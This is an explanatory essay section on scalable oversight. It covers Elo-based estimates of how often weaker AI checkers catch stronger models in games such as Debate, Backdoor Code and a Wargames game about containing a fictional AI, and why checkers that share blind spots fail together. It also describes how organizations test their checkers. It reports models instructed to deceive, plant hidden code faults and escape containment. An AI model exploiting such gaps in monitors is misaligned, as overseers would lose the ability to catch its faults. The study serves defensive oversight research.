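Most of these experiments test one or two gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a checker's chances change across many. They had language models play games in which one player tries to get past a checker. They rated each model in both roles with the Elo system, which chess players use. The checker's chance of winning is

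1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the checker's. When the gap is 0, the checker wins half the time. At 200, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the chance is 1 ÷ 4.16, or 24%. At 400 it is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and that skill need not rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to go through three stages as general ability increases. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, so slightly more ability doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises roughly in a straight line. Eventually it levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where more ability doesn't help a player beat a competent opponent. They found this pattern when they tested a simple counting game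 with a known best strategy.

The checker's chance of winning depends heavily on how steep the line is. Suppose the two players are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and every 100 points of general ability add only 25 points of skill at the game for either player. A 400-point gap in general ability then becomes a 100-point gap in the game, and the checker wins 36% of the time instead of 9%. If every 100 points added 200, the gap in the game would be 800 points and the checker would win 1% of the time.

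Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of checkers, which they call nested scalable oversight, would do better than a single check. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of game skill, and the rules give the checker a 300-point advantage. If the worker is 400 points ahead in general ability, a single check faces a net gap of 100 points and succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the checker is 100 points ahead at each step, so the chance that both succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. Without the 300-point advantage, two steps are less likely to succeed than a single check, because each has a 24% chance and the chance that both succeed is 6%.

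The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps in each game, at a general gap of 400.

| Game | The checker's job | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | The checker | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game | Find the one player with a secret role | The checker | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | The opponent | 10.0% |
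| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a role-play | The checker | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, which helps explain why Debate looks far safer. The differences in the third column are better evidence that the form of the check matters as well as the capability gap. More capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill rose steeply with capability and the checker's hardly rose at all. An organization that can make a check like Backdoor Code work more like Debate would benefit even if its checker stayed the same. The starting point matters too, since the checker gained more from capability in Wargames and still had the lowest estimated success.

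The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues calculated them by extending straight lines fitted to the game results, and assumed that skill never levels off. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents didn't clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest checkers, so the estimate of 10% seems to depend heavily on extending the line. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Success in a role-play is also weak evidence about a real computer system, so 9.4% isn't the chance of containing an actual AI.

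Overman and Bayati (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. On a modified set of programming tasks, several weaker overseers together kept a stronger agent's violations close to a chosen limit.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Several checkers are much better than one only if they miss different faults. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% when their misses are independent, but 30% when they miss the same faults.

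Most pairs are somewhere in between. Suppose a model can't see 20% of faults at all and misses one in eight of the rest by chance. It misses

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%

A second run of the same model lowers this to about 21%, but even a hundred more runs can't bring it below 20%. The problem is worse if the worker uses the same model too, because the worker will often have fixed the faults it could detect before handing the work over. The faults that remain are disproportionately ones the checker can't detect either.

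OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, and the Anthropic reviewers that vote on one another's findings also share a model. A second look by the same model can still help because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, showing that a program is wrong usually takes less searching than writing a correct one. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that in Anthropic's tests of structured file generation, a separate grader that compared Claude's work with a list of requirements raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

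For *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo went through five weeks of their own logs and found 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough. Twelve of the 29 reviews concerned a single large change, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself decided which findings were valid. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. The repeated tests are stronger evidence. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed.

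That last case matches a broader finding. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models, adjusting for agreement expected by chance. They found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If this trend continues, buying a second model from another company to check the first will provide less independence as models improve.

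In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, weighted voting produced the highest accuracy among panels of people, but no method of combining AI judges' decisions significantly improved on their starting accuracy, even with more judges.

Code review tools flag different things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. He takes this as a reason to run two tools that differ in design. But if most of the flags were right, each tool missed most of what the others found, which is a problem for anyone who uses only one. The result also doesn't show how many faults all four missed.

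### Who checks the checker?

Someone has to decide whether to trust an AI checker's verdict. Another AI system could check the verdict, but then someone has to check that system. Osmani warns that when one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, the people who accept the code have only "borrowed confidence", because nobody has understood the change.

Organizations can stop this regress, partly because the checker's job can be much narrower than the worker's. A checker may only have to decide whether a program sends customer data outside the company. Sometimes the checker doesn't need to be a language model. Osmani recommends property tests, in which a developer writes a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance never goes below zero, and ordinary software tries thousands of inputs to find an exception. The software doesn't share the agent's blind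 spots, and a person can read the rule in a few seconds.

The organization can also test the checker on planted or known faults. If the checker finds 90 of 100 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case and rejects any change to its reviewer that doesn't raise the score. Paddo says they have never scored their own reviewers. Such tests work much better for an AI checker than for a person, who would soon tire of them or learn to recognize them. But they cover only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of or run into.

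People can find other kinds of fault by sampling the work that the checker passed, but this is slow. The team's AI checker flags 60% of the 20 faults that occur each day, which leaves 8 faulty items among about 1,950 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 10 of these a day and recognizes 70% of faults will find one about every 35 working days. If the checker's detection rate fell by half, she would find one about every 20 days, and it would take months to be sure that anything had changed. A set of planted faults would reveal the drop in a day, but only if the drop affected the kinds of fault that were planted.

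The organization also has to keep the AI checker's approval separate from a person's. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of its training material, warns that GitHub, where many companies keep their code, can count a bot's approval toward the number a change requires. A change that needs two approvals may then go through without a second person seeing it. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from named people who own that part of the code, and keeping their passwords and keys away from agents.

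Planted faults and samples still depend on people who can recognize a fault. If the worker's faults are too subtle for any person to recognize, the sample will look clean and nobody will know which faults to plant. The organization can then judge the checker only by what happens after the work takes effect.
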